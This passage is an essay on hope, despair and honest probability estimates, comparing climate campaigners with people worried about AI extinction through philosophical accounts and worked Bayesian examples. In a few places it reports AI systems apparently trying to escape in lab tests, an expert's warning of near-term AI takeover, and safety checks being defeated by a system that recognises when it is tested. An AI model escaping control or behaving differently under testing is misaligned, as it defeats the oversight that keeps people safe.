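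Richard (2026), in *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*, found the film a little disappointing. He thought it mainly tried to present both sides, and he wasn't convinced that the main question was whether to have children.

The word is older than the film. Oliver Burkeman used it about the climate in *Apocaloptimism*, an April 2020 article for New Philosopher's climate edition. The article opens with a NASA scientist's statement that every decade since the 1960s has been warmer than the one before. On a podcast from before the film, Farmer gave a nearly identical word an optimistic meaning, the belief that things may be falling apart but will turn out okay in the end.

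The American sociologist Dana Fisher uses a longer version in the title of her January 2024 essay, "The Case for Climate Apocalyptic Optimism", listed on TIME's *Dana Fisher* page. On The Creative Process' *Dana Fisher* page, she says that people can still save themselves from the climate crisis, but only through a mass mobilisation driven by the suffering that climate shocks cause. De Nadal (2026) writes in *Dana R. Fisher, Saving Ourselves* that the environmental gains during the COVID-19 pandemic encouraged her because they suggested that a bad enough crisis can push a society to change.

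Fisher's apocalyptic optimism is a theory of how change happens, but Roher uses "apocaloptimism" to describe an attitude. He doesn't mention the climate in the interview, so he may not have taken the word from climate activists. Fisher's theory would also fit AI poorly if Soares is right. It requires disasters large enough to frighten people but small enough to leave them time to respond. Soares told Bateman that AI systems had already appeared to try to escape in laboratory tests, and that the companies were clearly not stopping.

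### Existential hope is something else

"Existential hope" is a different idea from the activists' practice of hope. It means the chance of an event that makes the expected value of the future much higher than before. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two Oxford researchers, introduced the term in a 2015 paper as a counterpart to existential risk. They called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story. For example, if a discovery raises the chance of a good future from 5% to 50%, the future's expected value rises tenfold. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, uses the phrase "existential hope" for a programme that encourages people to imagine good futures.

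This might help with the second step of active hope, naming what one hopes for, but it doesn't show people how to keep working if the good future is unlikely. Imagining a glorious future motivates Ladish, but it can also make poor odds harder to bear. In a speech at his wedding in 2015, Ruby imagined a world in which lovers never need to die. Ten years later, he wrote that expecting such a future had made the prospect of an early death more crushing.

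### Harm in degrees

The Society of Environmental Journalists' *incredible disappearing doomsday* quotes Sarah Kaplan of The Washington Post, who wrote that climate change "is not a pass/fail course". She meant that people can't avoid the effects of warming altogether, but there is also no point at which they are doomed. Extinction from AI is much more like pass or fail, so this comfort seems not to apply to it.

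One reply is that delay comes in degrees. If a treaty only postponed a fatal AI by two years, eight billion people would gain 16 billion years of life in total, as much as 200 million people living to 80. For Ruby's daughter, two years would be a large part of a childhood. The time could also be used for research or for a better treaty. But delay doesn't justify everything. Under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued that a scheme that made many people's lives worse might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but was much more clearly not worth it for three years.

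Partial safeguards can also reduce risk by degrees. Suppose three independent checks each catch half of all dangerous systems before release. One dangerous system in eight gets past all three, and a fourth such check would reduce that to one in sixteen. This calculation doesn't hold if a system can beat every check in the same way, for example by recognising when it is being tested. Soares expects a system smarter than people to have that kind of advantage, but he grants that people might recover from some early losses of control. AI can also do great harm without killing everyone, and a safeguard that fails against a superintelligence may still stop a fraud or a cyberattack.

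These replies seem right, but climate campaigners still have an advantage over AI campaigners, because scientists can measure warming and estimate a policy's effect on it. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction from 40% to 39% will never see the difference. If humanity survives, it would probably have survived without her, and if it doesn't, she will be dead too. She has to rely on estimates of a risk that nobody can measure. One commenter on Ruby's guide made a related complaint about very confident pessimists, arguing that the event has never happened before, no physical law settles the question, and even the people who first developed the arguments disagree about the odds. The first step of active hope, taking in a clear view of reality, is therefore considerably harder for AI risk than for climate change.

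### Three years or several decades

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. A takeover need not mean extinction, but three years is a very short time for a political movement. Solnit's favourite campaigns took about three quarters of a century. A protest that inspires a foreign poet years later would not help prevent a takeover by 2029.

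On the other hand, Christiano spoke of a high risk, which leaves a chance that the takeover comes later or never. If he meant 40%, there would be a 60% chance that the work still needed doing in 2030, and anyone who had exhausted themselves by 2028 would be missed. Soares told Bateman that superintelligence might arrive within the year or take ten years, though probably not twenty. He had been worried since 2012 and still considered the danger urgent thirteen years later. Someone who works to exhaustion because the danger is urgent may also find that it lasts that long.

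Scammell and DivineMango recommend an essay by Salamon that asks when it makes sense to borrow from the future, for instance by neglecting sleep and friends to finish something. She concludes that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but that most people won't help by burning out now. Anyone who ignored that advice in April 2023 and overworked for three years would have been exhausted by the spring of 2026, with the problem still unsolved.

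The climate movement's advice on burnout therefore transfers better to AI safety than its stories of slow victory. Scientist Rebellion's members wanted to keep going for another decade, and they too thought collapse might be only ten years away. Three years is still long enough for someone to burn out and recover. The shorter deadline should affect what people work on, since a researcher who trusts Christiano's estimate has less reason to start a seven-year project.

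### The few people who decide

Roher is right that the public has some say, but a citizen who wants to slow AI has fewer useful things to do day to day than one who wants to cut emissions. Billions of people burn fuel and many of them can burn less, whereas a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and a person who stops using a chatbot has hardly any effect on what they build next. This difference matters because the climate studies found the strongest link between hope and engagement when people were hopeful about actions they could take themselves.

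Soares would answer that a small number of decision-makers also makes an agreement easier. A treaty has to bind only a few governments and companies, and he says it wouldn't have to take away self-driving cars or the chatbots people already use. It would need a way to check that new chips aren't going into smarter systems. Bateman, who has worked on international norms for cyber operations, said such talks very often get stuck on monitoring and enforcement. The ozone treaty was also easier in one respect, because industry could replace the banned chemicals with others, while companies racing to build superintelligence see no substitute for it.

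In some ways nuclear war is a closer comparison to AI risk than either the climate or the ozone layer. A few governments control the weapons, the worst outcome could come within hours, and ordinary people can't reduce the danger through personal choices like taking the bus. Macy designed despair work for people who feared nuclear war and only later extended it to forests and the climate, so her method never depended on harm being gradual or on everyone contributing to it. Nuclear campaigners did have one advantage over AI campaigners, because companies sell AI to the public as a helpful assistant and nuclear weapons were never sold that way.

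## The charge that hope avoids honest credences

People who work for years at poor odds have a motive to think the odds are better than they are, and the suspicion that hope has this effect is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ancient Greek writers often saw hope as the attitude of people who know too little or fall easily into wishful thinking. Among people who fear AI, the bluntest version of the charge appears in *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a 2022 summary of a post by Yudkowsky. It uses "hope" to mean talking oneself into thinking that survival is likely, and calls this "a popular trick among AI doomers".

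Critics make at least four different complaints. They say that hope makes people's estimates more optimistic without evidence, that hopeful people redefine the word to keep its comfort, that hope keeps them committed to failing plans, and that hopeful groups silence pessimists or mislead the public. Any one of these can be true of a person without the others being true.

### Hope that raises the estimate

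The summary mentions another option for someone who does nothing because the odds are so bad. They can change their psychology so that they are able to act on a small chance as it stands, instead of changing their beliefs or, as Yudkowsky did, their goal. The summary describes this as ideal but very hard.

Hope as a practice, as in Macy's workshops and Kaba's daily discipline, tries to get people to act on a chance they would otherwise ignore. The objection in the summary is to motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true. It would still apply to people who practise hope if their estimates of that chance crept up as they did so.

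The philosopher Adrienne Martin has the clearest account of why hopeful people needn't avoid honest credences. Stonestreet, reviewing Martin's 2014 book *How We Hope*, describes her example of two cancer patients, Alan and Bess. Both badly want a cure but have run out of standard treatments, so they join an early trial of a drug that they know has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance.

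Martin thinks that different standards apply to different parts of Bess's hope. Her estimate should fit the evidence, so it would be irrational for her to call the chance 10%. She also treats the 1% as good enough to justify daydreaming about recovery, making plans and staying cheerful. Whether that decision is justified depends on her other aims. Somebody could object that it makes her neglect her children, for example, but not that it is false.

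Chilcott reports in *Should We Give Up Hope When All Hope Seems Lost?* that Martin allows hopeful people to rely on the outcome only if they have a back-up plan. So Bess can book a holiday for next summer, but she should also write her will. If she no longer sees a need for one, her estimate of the odds has probably changed.

Martin's account is a good answer to the claim that hope is by definition a change of belief. But it describes how a rational person would hope, and can't show how many real patients keep their estimate at 1%. Stonestreet points out that people also say "I can't help hoping", as if hope were sometimes involuntary. Their estimates could rise involuntarily too. *Wanting to pull clouds*, an outline for a book on the psychology of hope, links even hope that involves no lies or misconceptions to inattention, excuse-making and wishful thinking.

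### Acting as if

Pettit's *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) defends a kind of hope that seems open to the charge. He starts with the example of a builder who has agreed to renovate your house for $100,000. The usual advice is to plan as if the bill will be $110,000. You may still believe the builder, but you put that belief "offline" and choose furniture as if you had $10,000 less to spend.

Pettit thinks hope does the same thing in the opposite direction. Someone wants an outcome but thinks it so unlikely that they may lose heart. To prevent this, they act as if it will happen, or as if it has a good chance, and they keep doing so whatever the day's news. He admits that this involves some make-believe but denies that it is self-deception, because people can say openly what they are doing and why. He adds that they may refuse to listen to a "litany of evidence" against their hope, because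 hearing it might end that hope.

The comparison with the builder fails because planning for the bad outcome usually leaves people better prepared for both outcomes, while planning for the good one doesn't. If you plan for $110,000 and the bill is $100,000, you have money left over. But if the neighbours trying to save their hospital act as if they will win, none of them will write to the bus company about a later service. If they then lose, people without cars will have no way to see a doctor at night.

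Pettit is more persuasive about people who find a 10% chance so depressing that they work badly and lower it further. He says hope can give success "the 10 percent chance it really has". Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance if its members work wholeheartedly, and 4% if they lose heart. A member who expected the others to lose heart but now sees everyone working hard should raise her estimate from 4% to 10%, because their effort is evidence that the campaign is more likely to succeed. She has no reason to go above 10%, or to act as if the chance were 60%.

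The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has a similar example in *Climate change* (2014). A woman at the edge of a crevasse doesn't know whether she can jump it. She is more likely to make it if she believes she can, so McKinnon recommends jumping as if she can. Suppose her chance is 60% if she is nervous and 70% if she is confident. Confidence will help once she has started her run. But if there is a bridge two hours away, she has to decide whether to jump at all, and for that she needs to know that her chance is 70% even if she is confident. Most decisions in a long campaign are more like choosing between the jump and the bridge than like making the jump.

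### From 5% to 15% in six months

Suppose a campaigner wants her government to cancel a planned coal mine. In January she puts the chance at 5%. She then practises hope for six months, naming what she wants and taking a step towards it each week. In July she puts the chance at 15%.

Her odds have gone from 1 in 19 to 3 in 17, so they have risen by a factor of

(3/17) ÷ (1/19) ≈ 3.4.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing an estimate in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by a ratio. The ratio shows how much likelier the evidence is if the campaign will succeed than if it will fail. The campaigner should therefore be able to name things she has learned since January that are, taken together, about 3.4 times likelier if the mine will be cancelled. With some invented figures, her list might look like this:

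| What happened | How likely if the campaign will succeed | How likely if it will fail | Ratio | What 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank withdrew its loan for the mine | 35% | 10% | 3.5 | 15.6% |
| The minister's staff agreed to a meeting | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| She came to enjoy the weekly meetings | 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% |
| A court rejected a legal challenge | 40% | 70% | 0.6 | 2.9% |

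The bank's withdrawal would justify the new estimate by itself, but the meeting with the minister's staff would not, because they meet plenty of people who go on to lose. Seven independent clues that weak would be enough, since 1.2 to the seventh power is about 3.6. But seven friendly remarks from the same official are not much better than one, and she also has to count the bad news.

The January estimate may have been wrong, perhaps because she compared the mine with power stations, which governments cancel less often. If so, she can name the mistake. She can also count her group's growth from 12 members to 300 as new evidence, unless she had already assumed it in January. If she can't point to a mistake or new evidence, hope has altered her forecast.

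Moellendorf's *Hope and Reasons* sets a stricter standard, allowing people to hope only if they have adequate reasons. *Climate Hope*, a review in La Vie des idées of his book on the climate, explains that he wants hope to rest on "hope-makers", evidence that shows the outcome is possible and also makes it more probable. Hope as a practice requires less. The campaigner needed no good news to start work when her estimate was 5%, though she does need some to raise it to 15%.

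A whole movement could test its members' estimates more thoroughly. Someone who honestly says 5% in January can't expect to say 15% in July, because if she expected good news she would already have raised her estimate. Suppose 100 people on separate campaigns all start at 5%. By July some estimates should be higher and others lower, with an average still near 5%. If nearly everyone has risen to about 15%, either they all started too low or the practice of hope has raised their estimates. The results would eventually help to show which, since about five campaigns should succeed if 5% was right and about fifteen if 15% was. People worried about extinction can also compare their estimates over time, but they can't wait for a hundred outcomes to check them against.

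### Keeping the word and its comfort

The complaint about meaning is roughly that hope reassures people because it sounds like a claim about the odds, but campaigners deny that it is one when questioned. For example, a campaigner says she has hope, and her listeners feel reassured. When one of them asks about the odds, she replies that hope was never about the odds. If she had said at the start that she expected to lose and would carry on anyway, nobody would have felt reassured.

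Readers raised something like this charge in response to *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2023). Hatfield-Dodds had left a PhD in Australia to work at the AI company Anthropic out of concern about extinction. He calls despair "neither instrumentally nor terminally valuable" (neither useful nor good in itself) and lists reasons for hope partly to "rebalance the emotional scales". One commenter asked for a second list, for people who like accurate beliefs, giving the truths that the first had left out because they didn't further hope.

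Hatfield-Dodds denied having written the essay that way, and described hope as an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. But the reply included a second list, in which Hatfield-Dodds found a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% chance, and thought researchers were unlikely to understand the inside of AI systems well enough by the time they needed to. Hatfield-Dodds also called a 95% chance of human extinction within their own lifetime credible, and awful.

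This frank answer shows that the commenter asked a good question. A reader could easily take a list of reasons for hope as evidence that the odds are fairly good, and few would guess from the title that its author found a figure of 95% credible.

Philosophers' standard account separates hope from expectation, and so does anyone who says "I hope so, but I doubt it". Activists didn't invent the distinction to escape criticism. But a speaker can mislead listeners by expressing hope and letting them hear expectation. An easy test is to replace the word "hope" with what it is supposed to mean, for example, "I think we have about a 5% chance, and I'm going to keep working." A speaker who feels that this leaves out something important was probably relying on the suggestion of better odds.

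Hope can be uncomfortable. A 2022 New Statesman essay argues that hoping well means being realistic about probabilities, and that people hold on to a possibility so they can keep acting, even though hope may hurt more than despair. Bess would probably sleep better if she stopped thinking about the drug. But a painful belief can be as inaccurate as a pleasant one, so her pain doesn't show that her estimate is right.

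### Staying with a failing plan

Pettit values hope partly because it keeps people steady while the evidence fluctuates. He has a point, since someone whose estimate moves between 3% and 8% with each day's news shouldn't keep changing their plans. But a person who refuses to hear bad news can't tell whether the estimate is fluctuating or has dropped sharply.

The philosopher Catherine Rioux explains why people feel tempted to avoid honest credences. Anyone who pursues a difficult long-term goal will meet a lot of evidence that they may fail. If seriously deciding to pursue the goal required believing they would succeed, they would have to believe against the evidence. Rioux argues that they can hope to succeed instead. For example, if half the students on a doctoral programme drop out, a new student can commit herself to finishing while putting her chance at 50%. Hope removes one motive for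 self-deception, but it doesn't settle when she should quit.

McGeer's *The Art of Good Hope* (2004) describes in more detail how hope goes wrong. She thinks hope is essential to human agency because people have to explore what they might be able to do as well as what they can do already. They can't opt out of hoping, so the useful question is whether they hope well. She considers overestimating the odds a danger of hope, but not a necessary part of it.

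McGeer takes her examples from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Fred Vincy expects to inherit his uncle's property, runs up debts in the meantime and costs a friend's family their savings. McGeer calls this wishful hope, because Fred leaves the work to providence. Nicholas Bulstrode, a pious banker, works very hard, but he is so eager to serve God through his business that he cheats a widow's daughter out of her inheritance and persuades himself that God would approve. McGeer calls this wilful hope. People who hope this way treat others as tools, and their hope collapses when the goal is out of reach.

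Activists who practise hope are in more danger of becoming like Bulstrode in Middlemarch than like Fred. Fred waits, so he isn't practising anything. Bulstrode acts for his aim every day for years, which meets the definition of hope as a practice, but acting regularly for an aim doesn't protect anyone from lying to themselves about it.

McGeer's alternative is responsive hope, which depends on other people. Friends who are good at this support someone's efforts but also question the goal and how the person is pursuing it. People who hope well change their goal when they find they can't reach it. Dorothea Brooke, in the same novel, refuses to finish her dead husband's scholarly project because she doesn't believe in it, and supports a new hospital instead.

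Chilcott finds this too vague to help someone decide whether to keep going, and suggests setting a limit in advance. For example, a prisoner in an abandoned mine finds the exits bricked up, with more stones to test than anyone could manage in a lifetime. Each stone that won't move hurts the prisoner's hands and makes escape a little less likely. The prisoner decides on the largest number worth trying, say 6,032, and then tries that many without reconsidering the limit. Even if stone 6,033 was the loose one, the prisoner has nothing to regret. A prisoner with no limit has the best chance of getting out if there is a way, but will waste a lifetime if there isn't.

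A limit on attempts is better than none, but new evidence matters too. A prisoner should think again if he hears digging on the other side after 200 stones, or if he learns that the wall is ten metres thick.

Some hopes are immune to evidence. Martin discusses Plenty Coups, a Crow chief who hoped for a new way of life for his people when European settlement had made the old one impossible, though he could not imagine what the new one would be. Stonestreet explains that on Martin's view, nothing in experience can decisively count against such a hope, because nobody can say what its failure would look like. This may have been a great strength for people who had lost their way of life, but it would be a serious fault in a campaign strategy, because campaigners need to be able to see when a strategy has failed.

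### Keeping pessimists quiet

Pettit thinks groups need hope because each member will do her share only if she expects the others to do theirs. Members set aside their doubts through a kind of ceremony in which everyone agrees to act as if the others will contribute and the effort will work. He says groups break up when members go back to relying on their private estimates.

If he is right, a member who says the chance is 3% threatens the group, and the others have a reason to keep her quiet. This can mislead everyone even if nobody lies. Suppose ten members privately put the chance of success at 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20%, an average of about 7%. If the four members with the lowest estimates say nothing, the estimates anyone hears average 10.5%, and newcomers will take that as the group's view.

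Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* describes how hiding their feelings harms people. Nguyen imagines a climate scientist who grows more desperate every year but knows that world leaders will ignore her if she sounds shrill, and activists who fear they won't be able to organise the next protest if they give in to despair. Nguyen borrows the term "affective injustice" from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan for situations in which people who already suffer from a wrong have the extra burden of choosing between a fitting response to it and a useful one.

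Pessimists can silence people too, as the Facebook group for followers of Deep Adaptation did.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2024) suggests a better rule in a discussion of Yudkowsky. He finds Yudkowsky overconfident but thinks this mostly doesn't matter, because all anyone can reasonably expect of Yudkowsky is his own expert judgement. A group that follows this rule can still ask a member not to repeat her forecast at every meeting, but it can't ask her for a number she doesn't believe. It also doesn't need Pettit's ceremony to keep people working. A promise to stay for a fixed time would be enough, as it would for the friends starting a band.

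McKinnon also wants campaigners to be frank with the public about the scale of climate change and the sacrifices needed. She argues that they needn't worry that this justifies despair, because despair about one's own contribution rests on a mistake.

### When despair fits the facts

McKinnon uses "despair" to mean the judgement that an aim is impossible or extremely unlikely. She has in mind people who understand and care about climate change but do nothing because they think their own emissions make no difference.

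McKinnon's main reply uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Someone is wired to a torture machine with a thousand switches. Each switch seems to add too little current for the victim to notice, but the pain is terrible when all of them are on. If no switch ever made a noticeable difference, the victim would feel the same after a thousand switches as after none. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. McKinnon argues that, similarly, at least one emission must have made climate change perceptibly worse, and yours could be the next to do so.

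This refutes people who say that their emissions can't possibly matter, but not those who say that theirs are extremely unlikely to matter, whom McKinnon also counts as despairing. In Kagan's example, one switch in a thousand is enough to prove the point. A better answer, from physics, is that each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same small amount of warming.

In an interview with The Irish Times (2022), McKinnon argues more broadly that some options are always better than others. She imagines the last few thousand people on a ravaged island. Their leaders could burn everything in an enormous bonfire and dance around it, or share what is left so that some people survive. She is right that the choice would still matter. But the argument assumes that some people could survive, so it offers less to those who expect extinction.

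Nguyen accepts that individual actions can make a difference but still thinks despair fits the facts. The emissions from a flight may harm people on another continent many decades later. The number of people affected is too large to imagine, and governments are failing to act. Nguyen thinks someone who knows all this and feels no despair is missing something, much like a person who feels no anger at an injustice.

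All of this shows that acting on climate change is hard and often discouraging. Nguyen goes further and says that despair represents a situation as closed to intervention, and evidence can contradict that view of the situation. The United Nations' projection of warming under current policies fell between 2024 and 2025, mostly for reasons other than changes in method. That fall is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can affect warming.

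Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, make a more modest case. They treat despair as an intense, painful emotion about a great loss. One of their examples is a woman on Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, who expects rising seas to drive her from her home. Her despair helps her take in how bad this is. It can also give her a "reflective break" in which to rethink what she values and find new strategies, and it shows other people that she cares. Menges and Altehenger don't claim that anyone ought to feel despair.

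Their kind of despair is compatible with hope as a practice, because a person can feel it for a month without permanently giving up her aim. It is close to what Macy meant by "despair". Jakob Huber, a philosopher whose work Nguyen discusses, thinks that a temporary bout of despair can even improve people's hope by guarding against wishful thinking, complacency and fixation on one goal. But a fitting emotion doesn't provide a probability estimate, since the woman's despair would fit about equally well whether the chance of losing her home were 85% or 97%.

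Despair can be a comfort too. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes someone with multiple sclerosis who isn't very worried about the disease, being "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". The remark is partly a joke, but expecting doom can relieve people of other worries, such as saving for old age. It can also excuse them from trying, as Solnit says of people who are certain they will lose. And someone known for gloomy forecasts may find it easier to admit that humanity got lucky than that their reasoning was bad.

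Both sides have motives to misjudge the odds, and pointing out an opponent's motive doesn't show what the odds are. The same arithmetic applies to raising and lowering an estimate. To justify lowering their estimate of success from 15% to 5% over a bad winter, a campaigner needs evidence about 3.4 times as likely if the campaign will fail as if it will succeed.

### Four checks

The best time to record a forecast is before the workshop or the public pledge. The campaigner should write down the exact outcome, the date by which she expects to know, her estimate and her main reasons. Otherwise, by July she may misremember her January estimate without realizing it. In a group, members should write their estimates down anonymously before anyone speaks, so that the most pessimistic members' estimates are counted.

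The forecast should come from someone who knows the subject but has no stake in the campaign. The hospital's neighbours could ask a retired health official, who would probably start from how many hospitals in the same position have closed. A friend who wants to encourage them is a bad choice, and so is someone known for predicting disaster. Where experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, it is better to ask several and keep the whole range than to pick one. The outsider can also judge whether the campaigner's listed evidence adds up to a factor of 3.4.

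**Groups should decide in advance what would end the plan**, including evidence as well as a limit on effort. The neighbours might agree that if most of the board has publicly backed closure by the end of the month, they will stop collecting signatures and work on the late bus instead. Until then they can follow Pettit's advice and ignore the daily news, but on the agreed day they have to hear all of it. If they then adopt a new aim, they should write down that they failed at the old one, because otherwise they can keep moving to easier aims without ever counting a failure.

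The campaigner's estimate also matters when she compares her campaign with the next best plan. Suppose she could instead join a campaign against a gas terminal, which has a 10% chance of success and would do as much good if it succeeded. If her work accounts for a fifth of the chance in each campaign, joining this one would add two percentage points to its chance of success. If the coal mine campaign has a 15% chance, she adds three points there and should stay. If it has a 5% chance, she adds only one and should switch, but the ten points that hope added to her estimate would keep her where she is.

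Comparing ways to reduce AI risk requires more than one probability estimate. Haggstrom distinguishes pessimism about solving the technical problem of alignment from pessimism about people deciding together not to build a dangerous AI. A researcher can lose nearly all confidence that alignment will be solved and still think there is a chance that people will decide not to build it. If she writes down only her overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival, she may keep working on alignment without noticing that she could do more good working for a treaty.
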